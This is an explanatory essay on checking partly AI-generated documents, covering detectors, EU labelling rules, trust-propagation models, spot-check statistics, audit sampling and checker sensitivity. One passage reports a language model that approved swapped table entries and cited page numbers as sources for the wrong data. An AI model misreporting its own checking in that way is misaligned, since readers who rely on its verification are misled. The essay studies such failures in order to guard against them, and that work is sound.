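Other detectors need no key, because they look for habits of phrasing that are common in AI text. The NeurIPS chairs used one of these, Pangram. It divides a paper into windows of 250 to 350 words and flags each window that it scores as more than 75% likely to contain AI-generated text. Internal and external audits found a false positive rate below 0.1%. The chairs also ran it on 159 papers from a 2022 conference, held before ChatGPT existed, and it flagged fewer than half the windows in each. A Pangram flag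 is therefore good evidence that a generator was involved.

Pangram does much worse at finding small changes in mixed text. In a small test, the chairs took ten 100-word passages from the 2022 papers and had GPT 5.5 alter them in various ways. Pangram flagged none of the passages in which the model had made only edits the policy allowed, although the wording had changed substantially. When the model completed a passage that a person had begun, Pangram never flagged it if the model's share was 20% or less. This suited the chairs, who wanted a tool that would ignore permitted copy-editing, but a reader who wants to know whether copy-editing altered a claim needs a tool that detects those edits.

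Smaller windows locate AI text more precisely but miss more of it. In ten papers written entirely by ChatGPT, Pangram flagged all of the text with its default 300-word windows, 91% with windows of about 100 words and 62% with windows of about 50. Among the real submissions, the share with at least 90% of the text flagged fell from 42.7% to 12.7% when the chairs switched to 100-word windows. Missed text explains only part of this drop, because seven of the ten ChatGPT papers still scored 90% or more with the smaller windows. If the submissions that reached 90% at the default size had also been entirely generated, about 70% of them should have reached it again, but only about 30% did. Many were probably mixed documents in which a few generated sentences were enough to get a whole 300-word window flagged. A flag on a large window is therefore best taken to mean that there is AI text somewhere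 in it.

### What EU labelling law adds

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies that provide generative AI to mark its output so that machines can detect it. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Organisations that use AI must also tell readers when they publish AI-generated or AI-altered text to inform the public on matters of public interest.

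Both duties have exceptions that cover many mixed documents. Standard editing is exempt, and the European Commission gives correcting spelling and grammar as an example. An organisation also needs no visible label if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The law firm Stephenson Harwood reads the Commission's guidelines as requiring a substantive review, and notes that any material change by an AI after the editor signs off cancels the exception. But a public report that people wrote, a model polished and an editor properly reviewed can lawfully appear without a label. So can an internal company report, which is not published. A missing label is therefore no evidence that a document is untouched by AI, and a label on the whole document does not show which paragraphs to check.

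The machine-readable marks may become more useful. About 190 organisations had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice by the end of July 2026. According to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, signatories commit to combining signed metadata with watermarks, keeping existing marks where they can when their systems process a file, and connecting their detectors by 2 February 2027, so that people checking a file do not have to try each company's tool in turn. The code leaves it optional for providers to log their output, which is unfortunate for readers of mixed documents because searching those logs for exact matches could be almost as good as comparing versions.

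Watermark coverage will stay uneven. Anthropic is marking text worldwide, whereas OpenAI describes its ChatGPT watermark as a measure for users in the EU. Very short texts are a problem everywhere. According to Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, watermarking texts shorter than 200 tokens would harm their quality (cited in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). An altered sentence or an added reference is far shorter than that.

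### When untouched parts rely on generated ones

A person can write a paragraph unaided and still base it on a figure that a model invented. Comparing versions will not reveal this, because the generator did not change that paragraph. Computer security has two formal rules for deciding how far distrust should spread in such cases.

Suppose a ten-paragraph report recommends that a town open a new bus line. A model wrote paragraph 4, which gives the number of passengers that similar lines attracted in three other towns, and people wrote the rest. Paragraph 6, the passenger forecast, and paragraph 9, the expected income from fares, both use those numbers. Paragraph 10 bases the recommendation on paragraphs 6 and 9, and paragraph 1 summarises the recommendation.

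Kenneth Biba set out the low-water-mark rule in 1977. Every program, user and file in a computer system has an integrity level, which expresses how far others may rely on it. When a program or user reads something of lower integrity, its own level drops to match:

new level = min(old level, level of what it read).

From then on, the program may not change anything that ranks above its new level. The rule is meant to stop bad data from reaching good files through a program that handles both.

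If we apply the same formula to paragraphs, paragraph 4 scores low, and paragraphs 6 and 9 drop because they rely on it. Paragraph 10 then drops because it relies on 6 and 9, and paragraph 1 drops with it. Half the report now scores low, which seems reasonable because a wrong passenger number could affect all five paragraphs.

But Biba's rule also applies to people. The author read paragraph 4 in order to write paragraph 6, so she is now less trusted, and so is everything she writes afterwards. If she later revised paragraphs 2, 3, 5 and 7, they become less trusted as well. Only paragraph 8, a set of noise measurements that she had finished earlier and never reopened, is still trusted. Trust can't be regained under the rule. A colleague who reads paragraph 4 to check it also becomes less trusted, so the colleague's approval can't restore trust in the paragraph. If an office where people read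 each other's drafts followed the rule strictly, it would soon have almost no trusted documents.

This strictness makes more sense for computers, where a program that has opened a malicious file may do anything. But reading a wrong passenger number does not make an author worse at measuring noise. A reader should therefore trace which claims rely on which, and ignore the part of the rule that lowers trust in the author.

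The Clark-Wilson model, which David Clark and David Wilson published in 1987, adds a way for untrusted data to become trusted. It draws on business practices such as double-entry bookkeeping. The model separates trusted data, which people may change only through approved procedures, from untrusted data, such as anything typed in from outside. An approved procedure may accept untrusted data, but it must either turn them into trusted data or reject them. The model also requires a log of what was done, and different people must approve a procedure and carry it out.

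For the bus report, the editor could define a check on paragraph 4 that compares it with each town's official passenger counts and confirms that the new line opened between the two dates. Someone other than the author carries out the check and records the result. If the paragraph passes, it becomes trusted, and the four paragraphs that depend on it no longer have a suspect source. If the check shows that one town's passenger numbers rose by 2% rather than 12%, the author has to correct paragraph 4, redo the forecast and the fare income, and ask whether the recommendation still holds. Clark and Wilson would have wanted the check done before anyone used the numbers. Because paragraphs 6 and 9 already use them, the checker should also confirm that they were copied correctly.

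Trust now depends on how good the check is. Clark and Wilson require an approved procedure to deal correctly with any input it might receive. A program that tests whether a date is valid can meet that standard, but a person checking prose cannot. For instance, the check on paragraph 4 would miss it if the model had left out a fourth town where the new line failed. The record should state what the checker looked at, because the check justifies trusting the paragraph only in those respects.

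### Origin and truth

Even a perfect provenance record shows only which parts of a document the generator worked on, not which claims are correct. A claim can be wrong even if a person wrote it, and most generated claims may well be right.

Suppose the reader of a 200-claim report finds that 40 claims are generated and 160 are untouched, and that 5% of the generated claims and 1% of the untouched ones are wrong. The report then contains 2 + 1.6 = 3.6 errors on average. The reader would have to check an average of 20 generated claims, or 100 untouched ones, to find one error. It makes sense to start with the generated claims, but a reader who stops there will leave 1.6 of the 3.6 errors in place, or 44%, even after catching every error in the generated claims. The reader should check claims of unknown origin after the generated claims and before the untouched ones. For example, a claim that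 is equally likely to be generated or untouched has a 3% chance of being wrong.

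## What a spot check can and cannot show

A provenance record shows where to start checking, but few readers have time to check every claim in a long document. A *spot check* means checking some of the claims to judge them all. Suppose a reader picks 30 of a report's 200 claims at random, looks each one up and finds none wrong. How many of the other 170 could still be wrong? The answers below assume that the reader recognises any wrong claim among those checked, which real checkers don't always do.

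### Thirty claims checked, none wrong

If a share p of a very long document's claims are wrong, a claim picked at random is right with probability 1 − p, and 30 such claims are all right with probability (1 − p)³⁰. At an error rate of 2% that is 55%, at 5% it is 21%, and at 10% it is 4%. The usual convention is to stop at the error rate for which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%.

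This is the 95% upper limit. If the error rate were any higher, a clean sample of 30 would turn up less than one time in twenty.

The limit for n clean checks is roughly 3/n, which gives 10% for 30 checks. This works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who report operations without complications, since a run of successes does not show that the risk is zero.

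People often read too much into a small clean sample. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), a study of clinical trial documents, a language model helped settle the reference answers. Two experts agreed with all 24 of the randomly selected answers they reviewed, and with 35 of the 40 answers in which the model had least confidence. The researchers concluded that the reference answers were about as accurate as if people had done all the work twice, independently. But 24 clean checks are compatible with an error rate of nearly 12%, and the random sample excluded the 40 doubtful answers.

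The 200-claim report needs a small correction because the 30 checked claims are a noticeable part of it. The chance that the sample misses the first wrong claim is 170/200, since 170 claims went unchecked. If it does, the chance that it also misses the second is 169/199, then 168/198 for the third, and so on. Multiplying these fractions gives a 5.6% chance of missing all of 17 wrong claims and a 4.6% chance of missing all of 18. So 17 wrong claims remain compatible with the clean result, which is 8.5% of the report and 10% of the unchecked claims.

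More checking lowers the limit, but slowly:

| Claims checked, none wrong | Wrong claims still compatible with the result, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 50 |
| 30 | 17 |
| 60 | 8 |
| 100 | 4 |
| 150 | 2 |
| 190 | 0 |

The last row is easy to confirm. If exactly one of the 200 claims is wrong, n random checks miss it with probability (200 − n)/200, which falls to 5% only when n reaches 190. A reader who needs to be sure that nothing is wrong should check every claim.

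### How many checks to plan

A reader can also work backwards from the conclusion they need. To rule out M or more wrong claims among N, at 95% confidence and with no errors found, the number of checks is approximately

n = (1 − 0.05^(1/M)) × (N − (M − 1)/2), rounded up.

It takes 90 checks to rule out five or more wrong claims in the 200-claim report, and only 115 to rule out the same proportion (50 or more) in a report of 2,000 claims. A document's length therefore has little effect on how well a sample measures the error *rate*, but the same number of checks can leave many more errors behind in a longer document. After thirty clean checks, the longer report could still contain 188 wrong claims. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) examines this problem for AI-generated material.

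Measuring the error rate takes more checks than showing that it is below some limit. The standard formula for the number of checks is n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/e², where p is the expected error rate and e is the margin of error. For *Governance by Evidence* (2025), a human reviewer audited 1,000 of the 19,405 papers that an automated system had classified, giving a margin of about 3 percentage points in the worst case. If about 5% of the claims in the 200-claim report are wrong, the same margin requires 203 checks by this formula. Dividing by 1 + (n − 1)/N, where N is the number of claims, corrects for the document's small size and reduces this to 101, which is still half the report. For a single document, it is usually better to test whether the error rate exceeds what the reader can accept.

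### What 95% confidence means

The limit also depends on the confidence level. Thirty clean checks rule out more than 17 wrong claims at 95% confidence, more than 13 at 90%, and more than 4 at 50%. Auditors, who use samples to test company accounts, set the level according to the risk. *Thematic Review Audit Sampling*, a comparison of seven large audit firms by the UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC), found that the firms generally require 90–95% confidence for the most serious risks and 33–50% for low ones.

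The review says that auditors interpret a test at 95% confidence as a 95% probability that the accounts contain no serious misstatement. The calculation does not support this common reading. It gives the chance of a clean sample if the document is bad, but the reader wants to know the chance that the document is bad given a clean sample. The second figure depends on what the reader had reason to expect before the check.

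For example, the earlier estimate gave a report that GPT 5.4 had restructured four times a three in four chance of having about 4 wrong claims and a one in four chance of having about 78. With 78 wrong claims, a sample of 30 would contain no errors less than once in ten million tries, so a reader who finds none can dismiss that possibility. With 4, the sample would contain no errors 52% of the time. The reader should therefore still expect three or four errors among the unchecked claims. Checking 30 claims is an excellent way to detect a report with very many errors, but it is nearly useless for distinguishing a report with a few errors from one with none.

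The limit of 17 is thus a poor estimate of the actual number of errors. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that using upper limits in later calculations to be conservative may backfire. A reader who expected 17 errors might throw away a report that probably has four and spend a week writing a replacement that has ten errors.

### Why convenient checks do not count

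These figures hold only if the claims to check are chosen at random. The reader can number the claims from 1 to 200 and use a random number generator to pick 30, so that a wrong claim is as likely to be picked as a right one. Most people instead check the first page, or whatever they can look up quickly. Such checks can still find errors, but if they find none, the formulas can't be used to draw conclusions about the rest of the document.

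Suppose a reader can look up 120 of the claims in a minute each, and the other 80 rest on interviews, old reports or paid databases. If all 30 checks come from the easy 120, all of the hard 80 could be wrong without affecting the spot check's result. That case is extreme, but an AI may well make more errors on obscure facts than on famous ones.

Checking the first page is not a reliable test of the rest either. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) found more factual errors towards the end of long AI-written summaries of encyclopedia articles, scientific papers and government reports. The researchers used small models that are now old, so newer ones may behave differently, but a reader who has checked only the opening can't tell whether they do.

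IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), the Irish edition of the international standard on audit sampling, says that auditors cannot ordinarily use a block of consecutive items as a sample, because neighbouring items tend to resemble each other and differ from those elsewhere. It permits "haphazard" selection, in which the auditor picks items without any system while trying to avoid bias, for instance by not skipping items that are hard to find. But it does not allow auditors to apply statistical formulas to a haphazard sample. The FRC found several audit teams that had recorded their samples as random when they had picked the items haphazardly.

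An AI tool converted the official PDF of the FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025) into the web version, and according to a notice on the page, no person has verified it. The numbered paragraphs read correctly, but the table of factors that influence sample size has lost its contents and is full of headings that belong in a company's annual report, such as "Viability statement" and "Board evaluation". The last two appendices are also missing, including the one on how to select a sample. Someone who compared only the first page of rules with the original would find nothing wrong.

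The standard also covers items that the auditor selects but cannot test. If the paperwork for a payment has disappeared and there is no other suitable way to test it, the auditor must count the payment as an error and may not pick an easier one instead. The auditor may replace an item only if the test does not apply to it, as with a cheque that the company properly cancelled. A reader can follow the same rule by counting a randomly selected statistic as wrong if nobody can find its source, and drawing again only when the selection is something like a heading, which contains no claim to check.

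People who have to trust the result should be able to see that the selection was fair. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) describes an election audit in Merced County, California, where each of the four people present contributed two digits to the starting number of a public random number program. Anyone could then rerun the program and confirm which ballots it had chosen. An author who offers a sceptical reader a spot check could let the reader supply the starting number.

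Even a random sample of claims covers only the claims still in the report, so a spot check can't reveal what the AI deleted. *LLM_annotate* (2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to annotate what characters in novels do, then shows a person 100 random annotations to judge. In one test, the person rated 95% of them completely correct, with a likely range of 89–98%. According to the paper, this score doesn't account for relevant actions that the model failed to annotate.

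### Checking whole passages

It is quicker to check five claims from one passage than five from different parts of a report, because they often share a source. But if errors cluster, the second claim in a passage adds less information than the first. Statisticians measure the loss with the *design effect*, a formula that *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) attributes to Kish (1965):

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r.

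Here m is the number of claims checked in each passage, and r is the correlation between claims in the same passage. If r is 0, an error in one claim doesn't change the chance of an error in the others, and if r is 1, the claims in a passage are either all right or all wrong. Dividing the number of checks by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent checks.

If the reader checks six passages of five claims each and r is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the 30 checks count as about 10 independent ones. The upper limit becomes 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%, compared with 9.5% for 30 independent checks. If r were 1, the 30 checks would count as only 6, one for each passage, and the limit would be 39%.

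*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) cautions that putting the reduced number into the ordinary formula gives only a first approximation. It recommends a beta-binomial model, which here lets the error rate vary from passage to passage. With the same correlation of 0.5, that model gives a limit of about 20%. The 26% from the ordinary formula is therefore probably too pessimistic here, but the sample is still much weaker than it looks.

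Nobody seems to have measured r for passages in mixed documents, but there is some evidence that it is above zero. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) tested three AI tools on questions about a set of documents. It found invented material in 12 of 40 answers and observed that such errors tend to cluster. Even a weak correlation matters if the passages are long. With 25 checks per passage and an r of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4.

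Checking more claims in the same passage soon stops helping, because together they never give more information than 1/r independent claims, or two if the correlation r is 0.5. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found this limit in a related setting, where a language model judged the same item ten times. On the main test, the ten judgements gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

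The remedy is to pick claims individually from the whole document. If the reader draws 30 of the 200 claims separately, with every claim equally likely to be chosen, the limit of 17 holds even if every wrong claim is in the same chapter, because the calculation does not depend on where the errors are. Lindeman and Stark make the same point about elections, where auditors can learn almost as much from a random sample of 100 single ballots as from 100 entire precincts. With five claims per passage and r at 0.5, checking scattered claims is a better use of time than checking whole passages, unless each scattered claim takes more than three times as long to check as a claim within a passage.

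### Checking more where errors are likely or costly

A random sample can give some claims a higher chance of selection than others. A reader who knows which claims the generator wrote can divide the document into groups, which statisticians call strata, and sample each one separately. In the earlier report, with 40 generated claims and 160 untouched ones, an ordinary random sample of 30 would include about six generated claims. If all six were right, the reader could be 95% confident only that no more than 14 of the 40 were wrong. If the reader took all 30 checks from the generated claims and found no errors, that limit would fall to 2.

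That sample would provide no evidence about the 160 untouched claims. Under IAASA's standard, auditors may project the results from one stratum only to the items in that stratum. To trust the untouched claims, the reader needs either a second sample drawn from them or another reason, such as a careful review done before anyone used the generator.

Strata also help to show whether a document's errors are scattered or concentrated in particular parts. *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025), on using language models to label examples of English grammar, advises researchers to sample every part of the data to check for this. If the data have no natural divisions, it suggests using the batches in which the model processed them. For a report, each editing session could be a batch. If the errors all come from one session, the reader knows which work to redo, but finding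 scattered errors requires checking every claim.

The harm an error would do matters as well as its likelihood. Suppose the report's conclusion depends on eight of its 200 claims. A random sample of 30 misses all eight about 27% of the time, and on average includes only about one of them. Auditors face the same problem with accounts, where a few large invoices may make up most of the money. They use *monetary-unit sampling*, which selects individual pounds instead of invoices and then checks the invoice each pound belongs to. An invoice for £10,000 is therefore a hundred times as likely to be selected as one for £100.

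A reader can replace the pounds with points for importance. If each of the eight important claims gets 10 points and each of the other 192 gets 1, the total is 272. The reader lines the claims up, starts at a random point among the first nine and takes every ninth point from there, which makes about 30 selections. Each important claim covers 10 points, so this method can't skip any of them. Assigning the points takes judgement, as does any decision about what to check, but here the judgement is written down.

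If claims have only two levels of importance, the reader can use a simpler version, testing the key items first and then sampling from the rest. All seven firms in the FRC's review allow this. Here the reader checks all eight important claims and samples 22 of the other 192. If all 30 are right, up to 23 minor claims could still be wrong, compared with 17 claims of any kind after an ordinary sample of 30. Most readers should accept the higher limit, because the conclusion doesn't depend on any of those minor claims.

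### Deciding beforehand how much error to accept

The reader can judge a limit of 17 only after deciding how many errors the document can contain and still be usable. Auditors must make this decision before they test anything. Under IAASA's standard, they set a *tolerable misstatement*, the largest total error they will accept in the accounts, and choose a sample large enough to show that the actual error is probably smaller.

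The resulting samples are close to what the rule of three gives. The FRC entered the same case into each firm's sample-size calculator, with accounts worth £31.5 million, a threshold of £1.2 million for serious error, the highest level of risk and no evidence from other tests. The sample sizes ranged from 71 to 79 items. The threshold is 3.8% of the total, so the rule of three gives 3 divided by 0.038, or about 79 items.

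Suppose the reader of the 200-claim report can accept ten wrong claims. Thirty checks that find no errors are too few, because they don't rule out 17 wrong claims, but 47 such checks would be enough. A reader who expects to find an error can choose a plan that allows for one, which takes 72 checks. Two of the firms in the FRC's review make a similar adjustment when they test a company's internal procedures, raising the sample from 25 items to 40 to allow for one failure. The reader has to choose the plan in advance. Switching to the 72-check plan after finding an error in the first 47 gives the document a second chance to pass, which weakens the guarantee.

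When a sample contains errors, the standard requires the auditor to project them to everything the sample represents. If one of 30 sampled claims is wrong in a report of 200 claims, the projection is 200 × 1/30, or about 7 wrong claims. Correcting the one found leaves about 6. People who fix the errors they find and then call the document checked forget this step. Auditors must also ask what caused each error, and may treat it as isolated only in extremely rare cases.

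The auditor then compares the projection with the tolerable amount. Seven is below ten, but according to the standard, the closer the two figures are, the greater the risk that the true error exceeds the tolerable amount. The risk is large here, since one error in 30 is compatible with about 28 wrong claims at 95% confidence. Two errors would project to 13, which is above ten. Under the standard, the sample would then give no reasonable basis for a conclusion, and the auditor may extend the testing or ask the company to investigate and correct its own records. For a report, the second option would mean sending it back to the author.

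### Checking everything when the sample fails

Factories developed a different method, *acceptance sampling*, which uses the sample to choose an action without estimating the number of errors. *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941) contains the tables that the Bell telephone companies used to inspect parts. An inspector tests a sample from each batch and passes the batch if the number of defects is no higher than a set limit. Otherwise the inspector tests every remaining part and repairs or replaces the bad ones.

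For the 200-claim report, the rule could be: check 30 claims, and if any is wrong, check and correct all 200. A report then leaves the process with errors only if its sample was clean, and the errors can only be among the 170 unchecked claims. If the original error rate is p, the average rate afterwards is

p × (1 − p)³⁰ × 170/200.

| Error rate before | Chance that the sample is clean | Average error rate afterwards | Average number of claims checked |
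|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74% | 0.63% | 74 |
| 3% | 40% | 1.02% | 132 |
| 5% | 21% | 0.91% | 164 |
| 10% | 4% | 0.36% | 193 |
| 20% | 0.1% | 0.02% | 200 |

The average error rate afterwards never rises above about 1%, however bad the reports were. If a report had few errors at the start, few can remain, while a report with many almost always fails the sample and is then corrected in full. The average is highest when the starting rate is about 3%. Dodge and Romig call this maximum the *average outgoing quality limit*. When the rule allows no defects in the sample, their formula for it is 0.3679 × (1/n − 1/N), which gives 1.04% for 30 checks (n) out of 200 (N). They assume that inspectors never overlook a defect.

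The 1% is an average over many reports and can be badly misleading about any one of them. With a starting error rate of 3%, about 60% of reports fail the sample and end up with no errors, and the other 40% pass. The average is two errors per report, but a reader of a report that passed should expect about five. The same problem appears in Dodge and Romig's own table for a 1% limit. For batches of 101 to 200 parts, the table prescribes a sample of 32 with no defects allowed. It lists a one-in-ten chance of passing a batch with 6.4% defective parts, equivalent to about 13 wrong claims in 200.

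They therefore published separate tables for people who care about each batch and people who care about the general flow of batches. A publisher that handles hundreds of similar reports a year can reasonably rely on the average, but a hospital about to act on one report needs the limit of 17 or a larger sample.

The last column shows how much checking the rule requires. The rule saves a lot of work only if most reports are nearly free of error. At a starting rate of 5%, the reader checks 164 claims on average. Allowing a few errors in a larger sample can give the same protection with less checking. Dodge and Romig consider batches of 1,000 parts, of which 0.45% are normally defective, where the buyer wants at most a 10% chance of accepting a batch that is 3% defective. A sample of 75 with no defects allowed meets that requirement, but so many good batches fail that inspectors test an average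 of 340 parts per batch. A sample of 170 with two defects allowed gives the same protection and lowers that average to 205.

In their experience, the cost of full inspections also pushed manufacturers to find out what was going wrong in the factory. An editor might get a similar effect by returning failed reports to the authors for a complete check at their own expense.

### Widening the sample until the evidence is strong enough

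Factory inspectors go straight from a failed sample to checking everything, but election officials can expand a check gradually through a *risk-limiting audit*, which Lindeman and Stark explain. Officials draw paper ballots at random and compare them with the announced result. They stop once the evidence for the result is strong enough. Otherwise they keep drawing, until they have counted every ballot by hand if necessary. The *risk limit* is the largest chance that the audit will stop early if the announced winner lost.

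The simplest version keeps a running score, T, which starts at 1. If the winner reportedly got 60% of the vote, the officials might test whether the true share is nearer 59% or 50%. Each ballot for the winner multiplies T by 0.59/0.50, or 1.18, and each ballot for anyone else multiplies it by 0.41/0.50, or 0.82. For a risk limit of 10%, the officials stop when T passes 9.9. Fourteen ballots in a row for the winner would be enough, but on average the officials need to check about 120.

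The same method works for a document. Suppose an error rate of 10% would make the report unusable, and the reader expects about 2%. Each correct claim multiplies T by 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09, and each wrong one multiplies it by 0.02/0.10, or 0.2. For a risk limit of 5%, the reader stops when T reaches 20. As in the election method, the same claim can be drawn twice. After 30 correct claims T is 12.9, enough for a 10% risk limit but not a 5% one. Six more correct claims would bring T above 20. If the thirty-first claim is wrong, T drops to 2.6, and the reader needs 25 more correct claims in a row to reach 20.

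Unlike the plans for 47 or 72 checks, this rule lets the reader look at the result after each claim and decide whether to go on. A 5% risk limit means that if at least 10% of the claims are wrong, the reader has at most a 5% chance of stopping before a full check. It does not mean that the report has a 5% chance of being unusable after the audit.

The amount of checking needed depends on how close the decision is. If the winner's true share is 55% instead of 60%, the election audit needs about 480 ballots on average, and at 52% it needs 3,860. The number of ballots cast hardly matters. In Merced, officials confirmed a mayoral election with a margin of 192 votes by examining 198 of 7,120 ballots, all of which matched the record. A report's conclusion can also have a wide or narrow margin. If a proposed bus line would pay for itself even with half the forecast passengers, a short audit of the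 forecast is enough. If it would break even only when every figure is right, the reader will probably have to check them all.

Lindeman and Stark add that an audit may be "mere theater" if nobody can show that the paper ballots are complete and unaltered. A reader who checks a report's figures against a summary written by the same AI has the same problem, however carefully they choose the sample, because the summary may also be wrong.

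## Allowing for errors the checker misses

The limits so far assumed that checkers notice every wrong claim they examine. In practice, both people and AI systems miss errors. A checker's *sensitivity* is the probability of noticing that a claim is wrong when examining it. A clean spot check is weaker evidence when the checker's sensitivity is lower.

Suppose the checker notices 60% of wrong claims. That is a realistic figure. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI system for finding mistakes in published AI papers, and it caught 54 of 90 errors that the researchers had planted. If a share p of a document's claims are wrong, each check now turns up an error with probability 0.6 × p, so the upper limit after 30 clean checks comes from

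(1 − 0.6p)³⁰ = 0.05, so p = 9.5% / 0.6 ≈ 16%.

In the 200-claim report, the clean result is now compatible with up to 30 wrong claims, instead of 17. The checker would need about 51 clean checks to bring the limit back to 9.5%.

Even checking every claim can't prove that a report is free of error, because this checker misses 40% of errors. If three claims are wrong, it will miss all three with probability 0.4³, or about 6%. Estimates based on the errors it finds must also be divided by 0.6, the share it catches. One error in a sample of 30 projected to about 7 wrong claims in the report, but the correction raises that to about 11, more than the ten the reader was willing to accept.

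The factory rule of checking everything when the sample fails suffers most from low sensitivity. With a perfect checker, reports that started with a 20% error rate came out almost clean. A checker with 60% sensitivity misses 40% of the errors even in a full check, so about 8% of the claims in those reports would still be wrong. The reports that start with the most errors now also end with the most, and correcting only what the checker finds is a poor way to fix them.

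### Existence, support and omissions

Sensitivity also depends on the kind of error. An invented source is easier to catch than a misreported one, and if the generator deleted something, there is no claim to examine.

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested how well AI systems find invented citations and, separately, misreported ones. Their test, LePhantomCite, consists mostly of excerpts from American appeal briefs filed before 2022, with errors planted in half of them. The systems could use the web and a free database of court opinions. The table shows the share of errors that two of them caught.

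| Planted error | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 100% | 94% |
| The name and the reference number belong to different cases | 100% | 84% |
| Wrong page number | 53% | 4% |
| One or two words of a quotation changed | 95% | 72% |
| The case does not say what the brief claims | 83% | 66% |

The page numbers were hard to check partly because free copies of court opinions often lack them, so a better model would not solve the whole problem. Among the other errors, both systems did best on those that a lookup can catch. A reader who used Claude Code to check 30 citations from a long brief and got no warnings could be confident that few of the cases were invented. For misrepresented cases, the upper limit on their share would be 9.5% / 0.66, or about 14%.

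A checker may have access to a source and not open it. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 AI reviewers on 357 errors planted in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. The team's own system, Skepthical, has to download and read the cited papers, and it caught 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics. No other system caught more than 27%. Claude Code could also have fetched the papers, but its logs show that it never did. Skepthical had no such lead on machine learning papers, probably because the models had already learned more of that literature.

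A page number in the checker's report doesn't prove that the checker read the page. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), researchers swapped entries in a table of data taken from published documents. The language model approved all 40 affected cells and cited page numbers as sources for the wrong entries. The model is old, but a reader can guard against the same failure by asking for the supporting sentence and looking it up.

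Omissions are even harder to catch. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some of them by deleting text. Together, the AI systems found 93, and the seven they missed were all deletions. No system flagged that one paper was missing its statement that the authors had reported every measure and every exclusion. Without that statement, readers can't tell whether the authors picked the results that suited them.

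To look for omissions, the reader can pick 30 items at random from the earlier version, or from the data or interviews behind the report, and look for each one in the report. If all 30 are there, the usual limit applies to the share of items missing. If there is nothing to sample from, the reader can list what such a document should contain before reading it.

### Planting errors

The most direct way to measure sensitivity is to plant errors, as these researchers did. Someone other than the checker alters 20 claims in a copy of the report and lists the changes. The checker then reviews the copy without knowing which claims have changed or how many. If the checker finds 12 of the 20, the estimated sensitivity is 60%. If the checker also finds six errors that nobody planted, those are probably about 60% of the real ones, which suggests that the report contained ten and that four are still undetected.

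Twenty planted errors give only a rough estimate of the checker's sensitivity. If it finds 12 of them, its sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%, and at 36% the limit after 30 clean checks would be about 26%. Even a perfect score on a small test leaves uncertainty. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect*, tested an automatic scorer with 12 fabricated claims about computer code. The scorer rejected all 12, which shows only that its true rejection rate for such claims is probably above 75%.

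The planted errors also have to be about as hard to spot as the real ones, because easy ones, such as nonsense figures, would make the checker look better than it is. Litvak's first set was so easy that the models found nearly everything, and the errors had to be made subtler over several rounds. The editing tests suggest good errors to plant in a mixed document, such as a changed amount in a list or a condition dropped from a contract clause.

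Testing a checker is misleading if it is told how many errors to expect. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) compared AI proofreaders that were told the number of errors with others that were not. When GPT-5.4 was told the number, its score for reporting the right count rose from 0.58 to 0.99 (out of 1), while its score for identifying the right errors stayed at 0.20. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified more of the right errors when it was told the number, but a reader checking a real report can't supply that number.

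Finally, the result applies only to a checker that works the same way on the real document. When Zubeldia and colleagues used a one-sentence prompt to ask Claude Code for a referee report, it found 29% of the planted errors in astrophysics. With the same model and tools but long, detailed instructions, it found 61%. Knowing that an AI checked the report is therefore of little use without knowing what the AI was asked to do.

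### Comparing two checkers

The second method needs no planted errors. Two people check the whole report separately and compare their lists. Suppose A finds 12 errors, B finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. B found 8 of A's 12, so B's sensitivity is about two thirds. If B's 10 errors are two thirds of the total, the total is

12 × 10 / 8 = 15.

Suppose one checker finds 12 errors and another finds 10, and 8 of these are on both lists. A formula George Pólya proposed in 1975 estimates the total as 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. Together the checkers found 12 + 10 − 8 = 14, so about one error remains. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, proves that the estimate is usually close if the text has many errors and the checkers find them independently. With as few as 15 errors, though, the proof guarantees nothing useful, and the estimate is sensitive to luck. If the lists had shared six errors instead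 of eight, the estimate would have been 20, with four still to find.

The weak point of this estimate is its assumption that the two checkers find errors independently. Suppose the report also contains ten errors that neither checker could have found, because the sources are behind a paywall. Both lists would be the same and the estimate would still be 15, but the report would contain 25 errors. Errors that are hard but not impossible for both checkers to find also make the estimate too low, though less severely, because both lists then consist mostly of the easy errors and overlap more than they should. If the checkers specialise, the estimate can instead be too high. For example, if A mostly checks figures and B mostly checks references, they will find few of the same errors.

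### Shared blind spots

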